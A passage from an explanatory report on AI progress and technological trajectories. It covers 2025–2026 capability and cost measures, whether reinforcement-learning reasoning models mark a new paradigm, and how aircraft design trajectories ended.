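provided that the user can recognise a failure and try again. Take an invented case in which the price falls from \$10 to \$1 per million tokens, while a newer model uses 400,000 tokens per attempt instead of 20,000 and succeeds 90% of the time instead of 30%. The price per token has fallen by 90%. Each attempt costs twice as much, 40 cents instead of 20. The cost of a completed task has fallen by a third, from 67 cents to 44.

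*The Price of Progress* used the cost of running whole benchmarks, which includes the extra tokens. It found that a given level of performance became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, near or below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. That is still fast compared with the improvements of 3% to 65% a year that Basnet and Magee report for the technologies researchers had measured. The comparison is loose because their figures concern technical performance, while prices also reflect competition and what companies choose to charge.

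Buyers who always want the best model may see no savings. *The Price of Progress* also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. Much of this expense recurs with every answer, unlike the cost of training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that point but argues that any particular capability soon becomes cheap. Each capability can get cheaper without lowering customers' bills if they keep moving to harder tasks.

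GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how the two prices differ. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models for buyers, found that the model cost \$7.09 per coding task at its highest effort. That was about 15% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, which scored 7 points lower, so the price of OpenAI's best available result rose. It was also about 40% less than Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same score, so the price of reaching that score fell.

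Artificial Analysis plots scores against costs and marks the Pareto frontier, the models that no other model beats on score or cost without doing worse on the other. A series of yearly frontiers would be closer to what Dosi meant by a trajectory than any single curve. If the whole frontier moved towards higher scores and lower costs, the trade-off would have improved. If developers only moved along it, they would have got better scores by spending more money.

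### August 2025 to September 2026

The measures disagree about this recent stretch, which runs from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

| Measure | Start | Latest comparable reading | Apparent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (GPT-5) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) | Steady |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, best score | About 5% in July 2025, on the original problems | 97.6%, on the corrected problems | Very fast, then no room left |
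| METR's time horizon | 3.6 hours (GPT-5) | At least 16 hours (an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026) | Fast, then unreadable |
| Cost per coding task, OpenAI's best model | About \$6.20 (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) | \$7.09 (GPT-6 Astra) | Slightly more expensive, with a higher score |

The figure of 167 comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A gain of 17 points in just under 13 months is about 16 a year, compared with the trend of 14, but the pace was uneven. The best score rose by 5 points between August and December 2025, by almost 7 in the next four and a half months, and by less than 1 between late April and the end of August 2026, which an analyst at the time could have reported as a slowdown. Astra then added more than 4. Most of these changes of pace are too small to trust, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the leading model in August 2026, ran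 from 159.3 to 165.8.

The FrontierMath results look very different. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported Astra's score in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) and added that Epoch AI now considers Tier 4 saturated. Correcting the starting figure for the faulty problems only raises it from 5% to about 8%.

Such a jump can fit a steady index if Tier 4 has a steep enough slope. The formula gives a slope of at least 0.3, compared with 0.21 for ARC-AGI, so a fairly small gain in general capability would have carried models through most of the test. Mathematics may also have improved faster than other skills. Epoch AI's separate mathematics index can show this, while the general index hides it by averaging across skills.

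METR's measurements suggest that horizons doubled about every three and a half months until spring 2026, or faster, since the last figure is a minimum. The measurements can't establish the trend after that. At 5 index points per doubling, Astra would have a horizon of about 38 hours, more than twice what METR considers measurable, but this is a rough extrapolation. The index also isn't fully independent evidence, because METR's time horizon is one of its 59 benchmarks.

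Astra's lead may also be brief. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has taken the lead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65. That index uses different tests and a different scale, so its score can't be added to Epoch AI's series.

None of these measures gives good evidence of slowing over the whole period. The case for acceleration is stronger over a longer period. Epoch AI compares the 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, so the pace seems to have changed at about the same time as the method.

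Epoch AI's table makes the timing less clear. The best model of the older kind scored 126.2 in March 2023, 126.5 in February 2024 and 137.6 in February 2025. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a year of almost no progress with a year of 11 points, which is not far below the later pace. The early scores are uncertain, and GPT-4's interval alone covers more than 9 points. But if the table is roughly right, progress had begun to speed up before the first reasoning models appeared, and models without the new method also improved faster.

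## Did reasoning models begin a new paradigm or continue the old one?

Progress on Epoch AI's index sped up around 2024, while developers were changing how they improved their models. Until then they had mostly made language models larger and pretrained them on more text. Over the next year they put much of their effort into training existing models by trial and error and letting them write more before answering. Many people called this a new paradigm. It is one in Dosi's sense only if it shows enough of the four signs: changes in the knowledge base, the model artifact, the search heuristics and the dimensions of performance.

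### From larger models to longer answers

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Before it answers, o1 writes a chain of thought that can run to thousands of tokens. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74% on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an ordinary language model. o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and to 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000. Accuracy improved smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more computation while answering. But on some language tasks, people did not prefer an early version of o1 to GPT-4o.

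Ilya Sutskever and the other AlexNet researchers had expected better results from faster processors and bigger datasets. In December 2024, he told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that computing power keeps growing but the supply of text does not, because there is only one internet, and he compared training data to a fossil fuel, according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*.

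GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to support his view. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. However, *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how much benchmark scores should rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 and matched or beat the estimate. On that evidence, pretraining still worked, but other kinds of training had become a better use of resources.

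GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until recently, most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let them cut pretraining tenfold without losing performance. A developer could then spend \$20 million on pretraining and \$2 million on later training to match a model that had taken \$200 million and \$2 million.

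OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because it faced pressure from competitors and the methods needed many experiments and specially prepared tasks. The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included.

### How the training works

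The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of the method in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its own reasoning.
2. A program checks the answers by fixed rules. It compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs computer code on test cases, and gives a reward for a correct answer in the right format.
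3. The program compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

4. It adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to produce answers with a positive $A_i$ and less likely to produce those with a negative one.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each right answer gets a score of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails all 16 times about 85% of the time. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds fairly often, which in practice means a pretrained one.

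R1-Zero's reasoning grew steadily longer during training, even though the rules did not reward long answers. This is probably because a model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic per token, so writing more gives it more computation for a hard problem and lets it build on earlier steps.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million sampled answers. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Accuracy and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length, so part of the gain probably came from the higher limit. R1-Zero's answers also mixed Chinese with English and were hard to read. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training.

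### Curves for reinforcement learning

Developers had scaling laws for pretraining but nothing comparable for this new stage. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to look for one. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves after reinforcement-learning compute $C$:

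$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting share, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ controls how steep the curve is. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of one run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 processor-hours.

Most changes to the training method affected how fast the model approached the ceiling, but a few changed its height. Using more precise numbers in the model's output layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better with little compute fell behind with more, which Khatri and colleagues present as a case of Sutton's bitter lesson. Model size still mattered, as larger models reached higher ceilings.

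A prediction across one doubling of compute is far less impressive than a pretraining law that holds over eight orders of magnitude. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute were often almost indistinguishable over the range used for fitting. When they nearly doubled the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one also trained on code levelled off. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

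### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it better at problems it could already solve. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

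$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models on one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

A hypothetical example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and after training it solves them 90% and 0% of the time. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

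Lucky guesses might have inflated the original models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one test. The original model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it had given at least one correct answer with sound reasoning. They also found long answers in which an original model went back over its earlier steps, a behavior that DeepSeek had presented as a product of reinforcement learning.

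Some later experiments support them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolated 29 school mathematics problems that a small model answered incorrectly before reinforcement learning and correctly after it. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *Select and Improve* (2026) first taught models to reason forwards, backwards or both ways. Reinforcement learning then helped the models taught both methods to pick the right one for each problem. The models taught only one levelled off at about 50% or 60% on harder problems.

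Other results fit this account less well. On a planning task that their original model rarely solved, Cheng and colleagues found that training raised the share of questions solved in one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, but 12.7% of its answers used one that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. However, if the original model used a strategy in one of every 50 answers, a sample of 16 would still miss it about 72% of the time.

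Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to look more closely, since a computer can check every move. They pretrained small models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then trained them on puzzles by reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened moves the models already tended to choose. On hard ones, it could lead them to produce correct moves that had almost never appeared before, though it also reinforced some wrong ones.

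The evidence favours Yue and colleagues for short training runs on familiar kinds of problems, but it doesn't support a general rule that the original model limits what training can achieve. The distinction between gaining a new ability and using an existing one more reliably also matters less for long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so about 82% of the time. To a user, this improvement would look like a new ability, even though the model could already do every step.

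### Ord's cost argument

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that this kind of scaling would soon become too expensive. In OpenAI's charts for o1, using 100 times as much compute to answer raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale, the second slope is about half the first. Ord concluded that matching the effect of 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. In general, matching the effect of $m$ times more inference would take $m^2$ times more reinforcement learning.

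Each early GPT generation used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Ord estimates that matching the gain from one such step would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute, and therefore about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. Reinforcement learning is less efficient partly because a model may get only one reward at the end of a long chain of reasoning, whereas pretraining corrects it at every token.

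Developers could ignore this at first because they started from so little. If reinforcement learning uses $r$ times as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total by

$$\frac{1+10r}{1+r}.$$

At $r=0.01$ the total rises by only 9%, but at $r=1$ it becomes 5.5 times as large. Ord thought the leading companies were close to $r=1$ and might get one more cheap jump beyond GPT-5. After that they would depend mostly on longer answers, which cost money every time someone uses the model.

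Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that Ord had read his slopes from a few points on a chart whose horizontal axis had no numbers. A better training method can also change the slope. The best method in Khatri and colleagues' study had more than twice the slope of the one DeepSeek used, though the study worked at much smaller scales than o1. Answers can get shorter too. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million and cost roughly a third as much, despite its higher price per token.

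These replies weaken the 10,000-fold figure, but Ord's point about the small starting base does not depend on it. Reinforcement learning can grow from 1% of pretraining to the same size only once, whatever the slope. Epoch AI had made much the same point a month before Ord, writing that such growth probably could not last much more than another year. The index's steady rise through September 2026 doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI seems to have been improving its pretraining again by then.

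### Where the compute went, and the return of pretraining

Companies rarely say how they divide compute between the stages of training. The available figures are of uneven quality.

| Model | Later training compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Typical language model before late 2024 | About 1%, for all later training | Epoch AI's estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, January 2025 | 3.75%, for reinforcement learning | Processor-hours, from Khatri and colleagues |
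| Grok 4, July 2025 | Roughly equal, for reinforcement learning | Ord's reading of a chart from its maker, xAI |
| Composer 1.5, by May 2026 | More than 100%, for reinforcement learning | A statement by its maker, Cursor, at second hand |

The last figure comes from Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog, and concerns a specialised coding model, so it is weak evidence about general ones. Processor-hours also exaggerate reinforcement learning's share, because chips are idle for more of that stage. Epoch AI assumes in its estimates that chips reach 5% to 20% of their maximum speed in reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% in pretraining.

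*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) gives an indirect sign of the shift. A manager at Scale AI, which prepares training data for several leading developers, told Kantrowitz that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. This figure covers only one supplier's workload and doesn't measure compute.

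The chess experiments suggest why reinforcement learning's share might keep rising. Shen and colleagues found that the best share for their 20-million-parameter model grew from 5% to 32% as the total budget increased. Pretraining still mattered. A model's loss after pretraining predicted how well it would play after reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games improved faster in the later stage. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics.

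The best evidence about pretraining at the frontier appeared in late 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measurements of perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. It began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the gain was very large by GPT-6.2.

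The flat stretch fits a claim in SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, reinforcement learning and other post-training produced about 18 months of progress with hardly any help from better pretraining.

The chart may be unreliable. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss per token, so the chart may hide some early progress. Ord worries that the chart's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. A lower perplexity also doesn't show whether the company used more compute, better data or better methods. But unless the chart is badly wrong, Sutskever was mistaken if he meant that pretraining had no large gains left, though he may still be right if he meant only that developers could no longer rely on collecting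 more of the internet.

### The four signs, one by one

The knowledge base grew, but little of it became obsolete. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and developers already used it to make language models more helpful. For reasoning models, they also had to learn how to write tasks that a program can check, and how to stop a model from earning rewards without solving the problem. To train a model to use banking websites, for instance, trainers have to build practice versions that cover almost every step a user might take. But they still need to know how to pretrain a transformer, whereas engineers who switched from vacuum tubes to transistors no longer needed to know about vacuums and heated electrodes.

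The model artifact hardly changed. R1-Zero has the same layers and number of parameters as DeepSeek-V3-Base, but different parameter values. One could say that the artifact now includes the network's written reasoning. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, described o1 as applying chain-of-thought both in training and in use. But in 2022 people were already prompting ordinary language models to reason in steps.

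The search heuristics changed more. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, argued that models no longer had to grow to become smarter, because developers could give them more time instead. Developers started trying to improve models through practice tasks and longer answers, much as chipmakers turned to multiple cores when single ones stopped getting faster. But they still tried to improve models by adding computation, and they still used curves fitted to small runs to plan large ones. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, quotes Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, describing the shift as one in which what developers scale "changes a bit".

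OpenAI also kept to its core designs. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models would lead to artificial general intelligence, and the company dropped video generation to concentrate on them. Closing a product is better evidence of what a company excludes than a statement of belief, especially one that Brockman has an obvious interest in making.

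The dimensions of performance changed most clearly. Perplexity had been a good guide to progress while developers mainly scaled pretraining. By OpenAI's figures, perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while Epoch AI's index rose a great deal. Users now had to consider how long a model's reasoning took and how much it cost, and developers began to care more about whether a model could finish a long task.

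There is a good case that a new paradigm began in 2024. Models started learning from their own attempts as well as from human text, the main obstacle became a shortage of good tasks, and OpenAI's models improved greatly for over a year while still using an old pretrained base. Martinelli's study of telephone switches also supports this view, because she dated a new paradigm from a sharp change in heuristics.

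By that standard, the answer should depend on the knowledge base and the heuristics. The shift in performance dimensions matters less, because BERT and GPT-3 brought a similar shift without any new account of how networks learn. An unchanged artifact isn't decisive either, because drug research is a paradigm without a standard product.

On both of the deciding signs, developers added to what they had instead of replacing it. A better pretrained model makes reinforcement learning more effective, whereas better valves would not have helped a transistor maker. OpenAI went back to improving its pretraining once it could. Reasoning models therefore look like normal progress within deep learning, though they changed the direction of its trajectory. Scaling used to mean larger models, more text and more training compute, and it now also includes more reinforcement learning and longer answers.

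The answer would be different if a system learned to reason entirely from experience and outperformed systems that begin with human text, as AlphaZero did in board games. The new system's developers could then abandon much of what they know about pretraining. Shen and colleagues consider this impractical for language models at present, because a model with random parameters would almost never produce an answer worth rewarding.

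## How do technological trajectories end?

Reasoning models changed the direction of deep learning's trajectory without ending it, so older technologies better show how trajectories end. The theory and its historical studies point to four causes: designers reach a limit within the technology, new science makes another approach possible, buyers or governments start to reward something else, or a technology they depend on stops improving. Civil aircraft provide examples of most of these, often in combination.

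### Limits within the technology

The economist Devendra Sahal argued in 1985 that an object can't grow beyond a certain size without changing its form and structure. For example, if designers double every length in an aircraft, its wing area rises fourfold, but its volume and, roughly, its weight rise eightfold. Each square metre of wing must then lift twice as much. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the larger aircraft would have to take off about 41% faster. Designers can avoid this by making the wing larger relative to the rest of the aircraft, but that changes the aircraft's form.

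In *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)*, Koen Frenken and Loet Leydesdorff conclude from Sahal's argument that development within a paradigm must eventually end. This conclusion is stronger than the argument supports, because engineers may find a new form without leaving the paradigm. For example, the American aircraft maker Douglas gave its DC4 four engines instead of the DC3's two, but both were piston-engined propeller aircraft.

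The limit that did stop propeller airliners concerned speed. Between the DC3 of 1936 and the DC7 of 1956, Douglas doubled the speed of its airliners and increased their range and maximum take-off weight fivefold. But a propeller's tips move through the air faster than the aircraft does, because they go round as well as forward. If the aircraft flies at speed $v$ and a propeller of diameter $d$ turns $n$ times a second, the tips move at

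$$\sqrt{v^2+(\pi n d)^2}.$$

If a 4-metre propeller turns 20 times a second on an aircraft flying at 150 metres per second (540 km/h), its tips move at about 293 metres per second. That is close to the speed of sound at high altitude and about twice the speed of the aircraft. Air compresses noticeably at such speeds, and the Society of Flight Test Engineers' *Gas Turbine Propulsion* explains that this limits propeller performance.

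A technology can also run out of worthwhile improvements without meeting any physical barrier. Perez describes a typical trajectory as slow at first, then fast, then slow again as further work brings diminishing returns. Her example is home electrical appliances, which began with refrigerators and washing machines and ended with minor gadgets such as electric can-openers and carving knives.

### Looking for the break in 143 aircraft

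To find out when aircraft design changed direction, Frenken and Leydesdorff collected data on 143 passenger aircraft. For each one they took engine power, wingspan, fuselage length, take-off weight, speed and range, and calculated all 30 ratios between these six numbers. They divided each ratio by the sum of the 30, so that the results added up to 1. If an earlier aircraft has shares $p_i$ and a later one has shares $q_i$, the distance between them is

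$$I(q|p)=\sum_{i=1}^{30} q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The distance is zero if the later aircraft is larger or smaller by the same factor in all six respects. To test whether aircraft B marked a turning point between A and C, they calculated

$$I(B|A)+I(C|B)-I(C|A)$$

and called the transition critical if the result was negative. With $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ for the three aircraft's shares, this expression equals $-\sum_i (c_i-b_i)\log_2(b_i/a_i)$. It is therefore negative when C, on balance, carries further the changes that B made, and positive when C reverses them.

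| Sequence | Result | The middle aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| DC3 – DC4 – DC5 | +0.0290 | Larger, with four engines |
| DC4 – DC5 – DC6 | +0.1710 | Smaller |
| DC5 – DC6 – DC7 | +0.0136 | Faster, with a pressurised cabin |
| DC6 – DC7 – DC8 | +0.0037 | Longer range |
| DC7 – DC8 – DC9 | −0.0176 | Jet engines and swept wings |
| DC8 – DC9 – DC10 | +0.0251 | Smaller |

Up to the DC7, Douglas varied its propeller aircraft in several directions without settling on new proportions. The DC8 had new proportions, and the DC9 took them further. Frenken and Leydesdorff therefore distinguish two Douglas trajectories, one for propeller aircraft and one for jets.

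A negative result on this test doesn't by itself show that a change was radical, because a slow drift in one direction would also give one. The numbers also depend on the units. With weight in kilograms, as in the study, two of the 30 ratios (weight to length and weight to wingspan) make up about 74% of the DC3's total, but with weight in tonnes they would make up about 0.2%. The result for the DC8 is believable mainly because Douglas is known to have changed the engines and the wings at that point.

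### Another route before the old one fails

Engineers may look for an alternative while the old technology still works well. The historian Edward Constant used the term "presumptive anomaly" for a failure that engineers expect under future conditions but have not yet met. With propellers, engineers foresaw that vibration and heat would rise disproportionately, so they developed turboprops, rockets and jets.

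Propeller airliners showed little sign of trouble in the meantime. By Frenken and Leydesdorff's measure, the DC6 and DC7 of the 1950s were among the designs that most closely followed the rest of the industry. Boeing introduced its 707 jet in 1957, so the propeller paradigm was most settled just before its main successor arrived.

An alternative can also look hopeless for a long time. In the early 1920s, Edgar Buckingham assessed jets for the US Army's air service in *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes*. He calculated that at 250 miles per hour a jet would use about four times as much fuel as a propeller for the same useful power, and that the machinery would be heavier and much more complicated. He concluded that jets could not compete at the speeds then expected.

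Part of the reason is that a propeller pushes a large mass of air backwards slowly, while a jet pushes a small mass quickly. If the aircraft flies at speed $v$ and the air leaves at speed $s$ relative to it, the share of the stream's added energy that moves the aircraft forward is roughly

$$\frac{2v}{v+s}.$$

An aircraft flying at 250 miles per hour has a propulsive efficiency of 91% with a propeller stream of 300 miles per hour, and 29% with a jet of 1,500. At 500 miles per hour, the same jet would reach 50%. Buckingham's results also showed the jet's disadvantage shrinking as speed rose. His calculation was sound for the speeds he considered, but those were the speeds of propeller aircraft, at which a jet could hardly have outperformed a propeller.

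New science is only the start of such a route. *The structure of invention* (2007) explains that an inventor who starts with a newly discovered phenomenon must still create working parts and supporting technologies, each of which may raise further problems. Dosi and Nelson add that the science used in industrial research usually isn't particularly new. Decades can therefore pass between a discovery and the end of the trajectory it eventually replaces.

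### Different rewards

A trajectory can also end because people stop paying for more of the same improvement. Airliners became faster for several decades, but today's airliners cruise at about the speed of the Boeing 707. Concorde, which first flew in 1969, was much faster, yet Frenken and Leydesdorff classify supersonic airliners as failures because other designers did not follow their designs.

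Suppose a faster aircraft saves each passenger three hours but burns 300 more litres of fuel per passenger. It is worth flying only if passengers value an hour at more than the price of 100 litres. At 10 cents a litre, that is \$10. If the price of fuel quadruples, it becomes \$40, and fewer people will pay for the speed even though the aircraft is as good as before. Regulation can have a similar effect. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land because of their sonic booms, which ruled out many routes airlines might have wanted to fly.

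Physics also contributed, because drag rises sharply near the speed of sound. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Transonic Flow* notes that a supersonic aircraft needs enough thrust to overcome this peak. Engineers knew how to provide that thrust, so the limit was less whether they could build such aircraft than whether the aircraft were worth building. It is hard to say how much drag contributed compared with fuel prices or noise.

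### Dependence on other technologies

Makers of machine tools could keep raising cutting speeds only because others developed better blade materials. If those materials had stopped improving, cutting speeds would have levelled off even if toolmakers still had good ideas. Processor designers lost a similar complement in the mid-2000s when Dennard scaling ended. This was the rule that smaller transistors run faster at constant power per unit of chip area.

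A trajectory can also last longer when a weak complement holds back its rival. Propeller makers, for example, benefited from the poor compressors that held back the jet engine, which has to compress air before burning fuel in it. Buckingham found that a jet used far too much fuel unless it compressed the air at least sevenfold. The rotary compressors of the time could not do this, so he had to assume a heavy piston compressor with its own motor. Later engineers built better rotary compressors and drove them with a turbine in the exhaust, which removed much of the machinery that had made his jet unattractive.

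A slowdown caused by an outside supplier's inadequate component is hard to distinguish from a limit within the technology by looking at the curve alone, because progress slows in both cases. The supplier may restore progress by improving the component, but a limit within the technology requires a different design.

### Trajectory and paradigm

One paradigm can support several trajectories, as with civil and military aircraft, so one trajectory can end while the paradigm continues. Airliners stopped getting faster after the first generations of jets, but engineers kept building both civil and military jets, and military aircraft went on to fly at more than twice the speed of sound. Someone who tracked only airliner speed might have wrongly concluded that the jet paradigm had ended.

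Companies also abandon their own lines of design without leaving the paradigm. The Boeing 247 had 10 to 12 seats and lost to the DC3, which had 21 to 28. Boeing then turned to large four-engined aircraft, the 307 and the 377. Frenken and Leydesdorff's test gives −0.0093 if the 307 is treated as the successor of the 247, and +0.0383 if it is treated as the successor of the DC3. They interpret this as Boeing breaking with its own earlier design and joining its competitor's direction. But Boeing kept piston engines and propellers, and the paradigm was only just becoming established at the time.

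A paradigm also ends more slowly than the date of a famous invention suggests. After the 707, the industry took about 30 years to converge on a common jet design, the two-engined airliner. Turboprops, which drive a propeller with a turbine, remained in use on short routes. Frenken and Leydesdorff also cite earlier research finding that the threat of a new paradigm tends to prompt innovation in the old one. An old technology may therefore improve faster shortly before it loses its main market, and this improvement would look to an observer like evidence that the technology was safe from replacement.

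### Why the theory gives no date

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where one can assign probabilities to outcomes, from uncertainty, where one can't. Dosi and Nelson say that trajectories narrow what engineers expect but do not turn uncertainty into calculable risk. Engineers on a trajectory still don't know what future conditions will be, or how they will solve problems they haven't yet met. Dosi and Nelson cite studies showing that forecasts of research costs, and of the demand for new products and their profitability, are systematically wrong.

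Fitting a curve doesn't get round this. Basnet and Magee find that performance usually grows exponentially, at rates that vary greatly between technologies, but a growth rate contains no information about when growth will stop. One could instead fit the S-shaped curve that Perez describes,

$$P(t)=\frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}},$$

where $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ the early growth rate and $t_0$ the time at which performance reaches half the ceiling. Early on, this is almost the same as $Ke^{r(t-t_0)}$. If one doubles the ceiling and moves the midpoint later by $(\ln 2)/r$, the early part of the curve hardly changes. When the technology has reached a tenth of the lower ceiling, the two curves differ by only about 5%, which is often less than the error in the measurements. By the time the data can separate them, much of the slowdown may have happened.

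Knowing the cause of the limit helps more, but it isn't enough to predict when a technology will be replaced. Engineers could work out that propellers would lose efficiency near the speed of sound. To predict when jets would replace them, they would also have needed to forecast the progress of compressors and turbines, and how much airlines would pay for speed. The theory is more useful for deciding what to watch, such as rising costs at a known limit or a rival technology that improves under conditions the old one can't reach.

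### Is a slowdown enough?

Kuhn held that scientists do not give up a paradigm until they have another to replace it. Engineers have even more reason to keep theirs, because a technology that has stopped improving can still be useful. Airlines kept flying jets after speeds levelled off, and designers worked on other qualities. Boeing, for example, replaced four engines with two on its later long-range aircraft.

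A rival can displace a technology whose market is still growing. According to EDUCAUSE Review's *The Dynamics of Innovation*, companies that cut natural ice from lakes and rivers lost customers to ice factories while demand for ice and refrigeration was still expanding. Electric refrigerators replaced the household ice box after the First World War, and the natural ice industry had disappeared by the mid-1940s.

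A slowdown still matters because it makes it easier for a rival to catch up. If the old technology performs at level $P$ and grows at rate $g$, and a rival starts at $p$ and grows at a faster rate $h$, the rival catches up after

$$t=\frac{\ln(P/p)}{h-g}.$$

A rival that starts at a quarter of the old technology's performance and grows at 12% a year needs about 69 years to catch up if the old technology grows at 10%, but only 14 if it slows to 2%. If there is no rival, or if the rival grows no faster than the old technology, the old technology is never overtaken. A slowdown may also persuade investors and young engineers to try something else, which could create a rival or speed up an existing one, but they can search for a long time without finding anything better.

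So slowing progress can end a trajectory by itself, but it probably can't displace a paradigm without a rival. In practice, it is hard to know whether a rival exists. Buckingham looked carefully at jet propulsion, which would later replace the propeller, and found it worse in every respect at the speeds that mattered to aviation at the time. Engineers who see no alternative may be right, or they may be judging a rival by what their own technology does well.

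## What happened when smaller transistors stopped making processors faster?

Until the mid-2000s, the easiest way to make processors faster was to shrink their transistors, which also reduced the power each transistor used. After that, designers could still fit more transistors on a chip, but they could no longer run all of them at ever higher speeds. No rival to the silicon transistor had appeared. Designers looked for another way to use the extra transistors, much as developers of language models later looked for ways to improve their models beyond pretraining.

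### Dennard's rules

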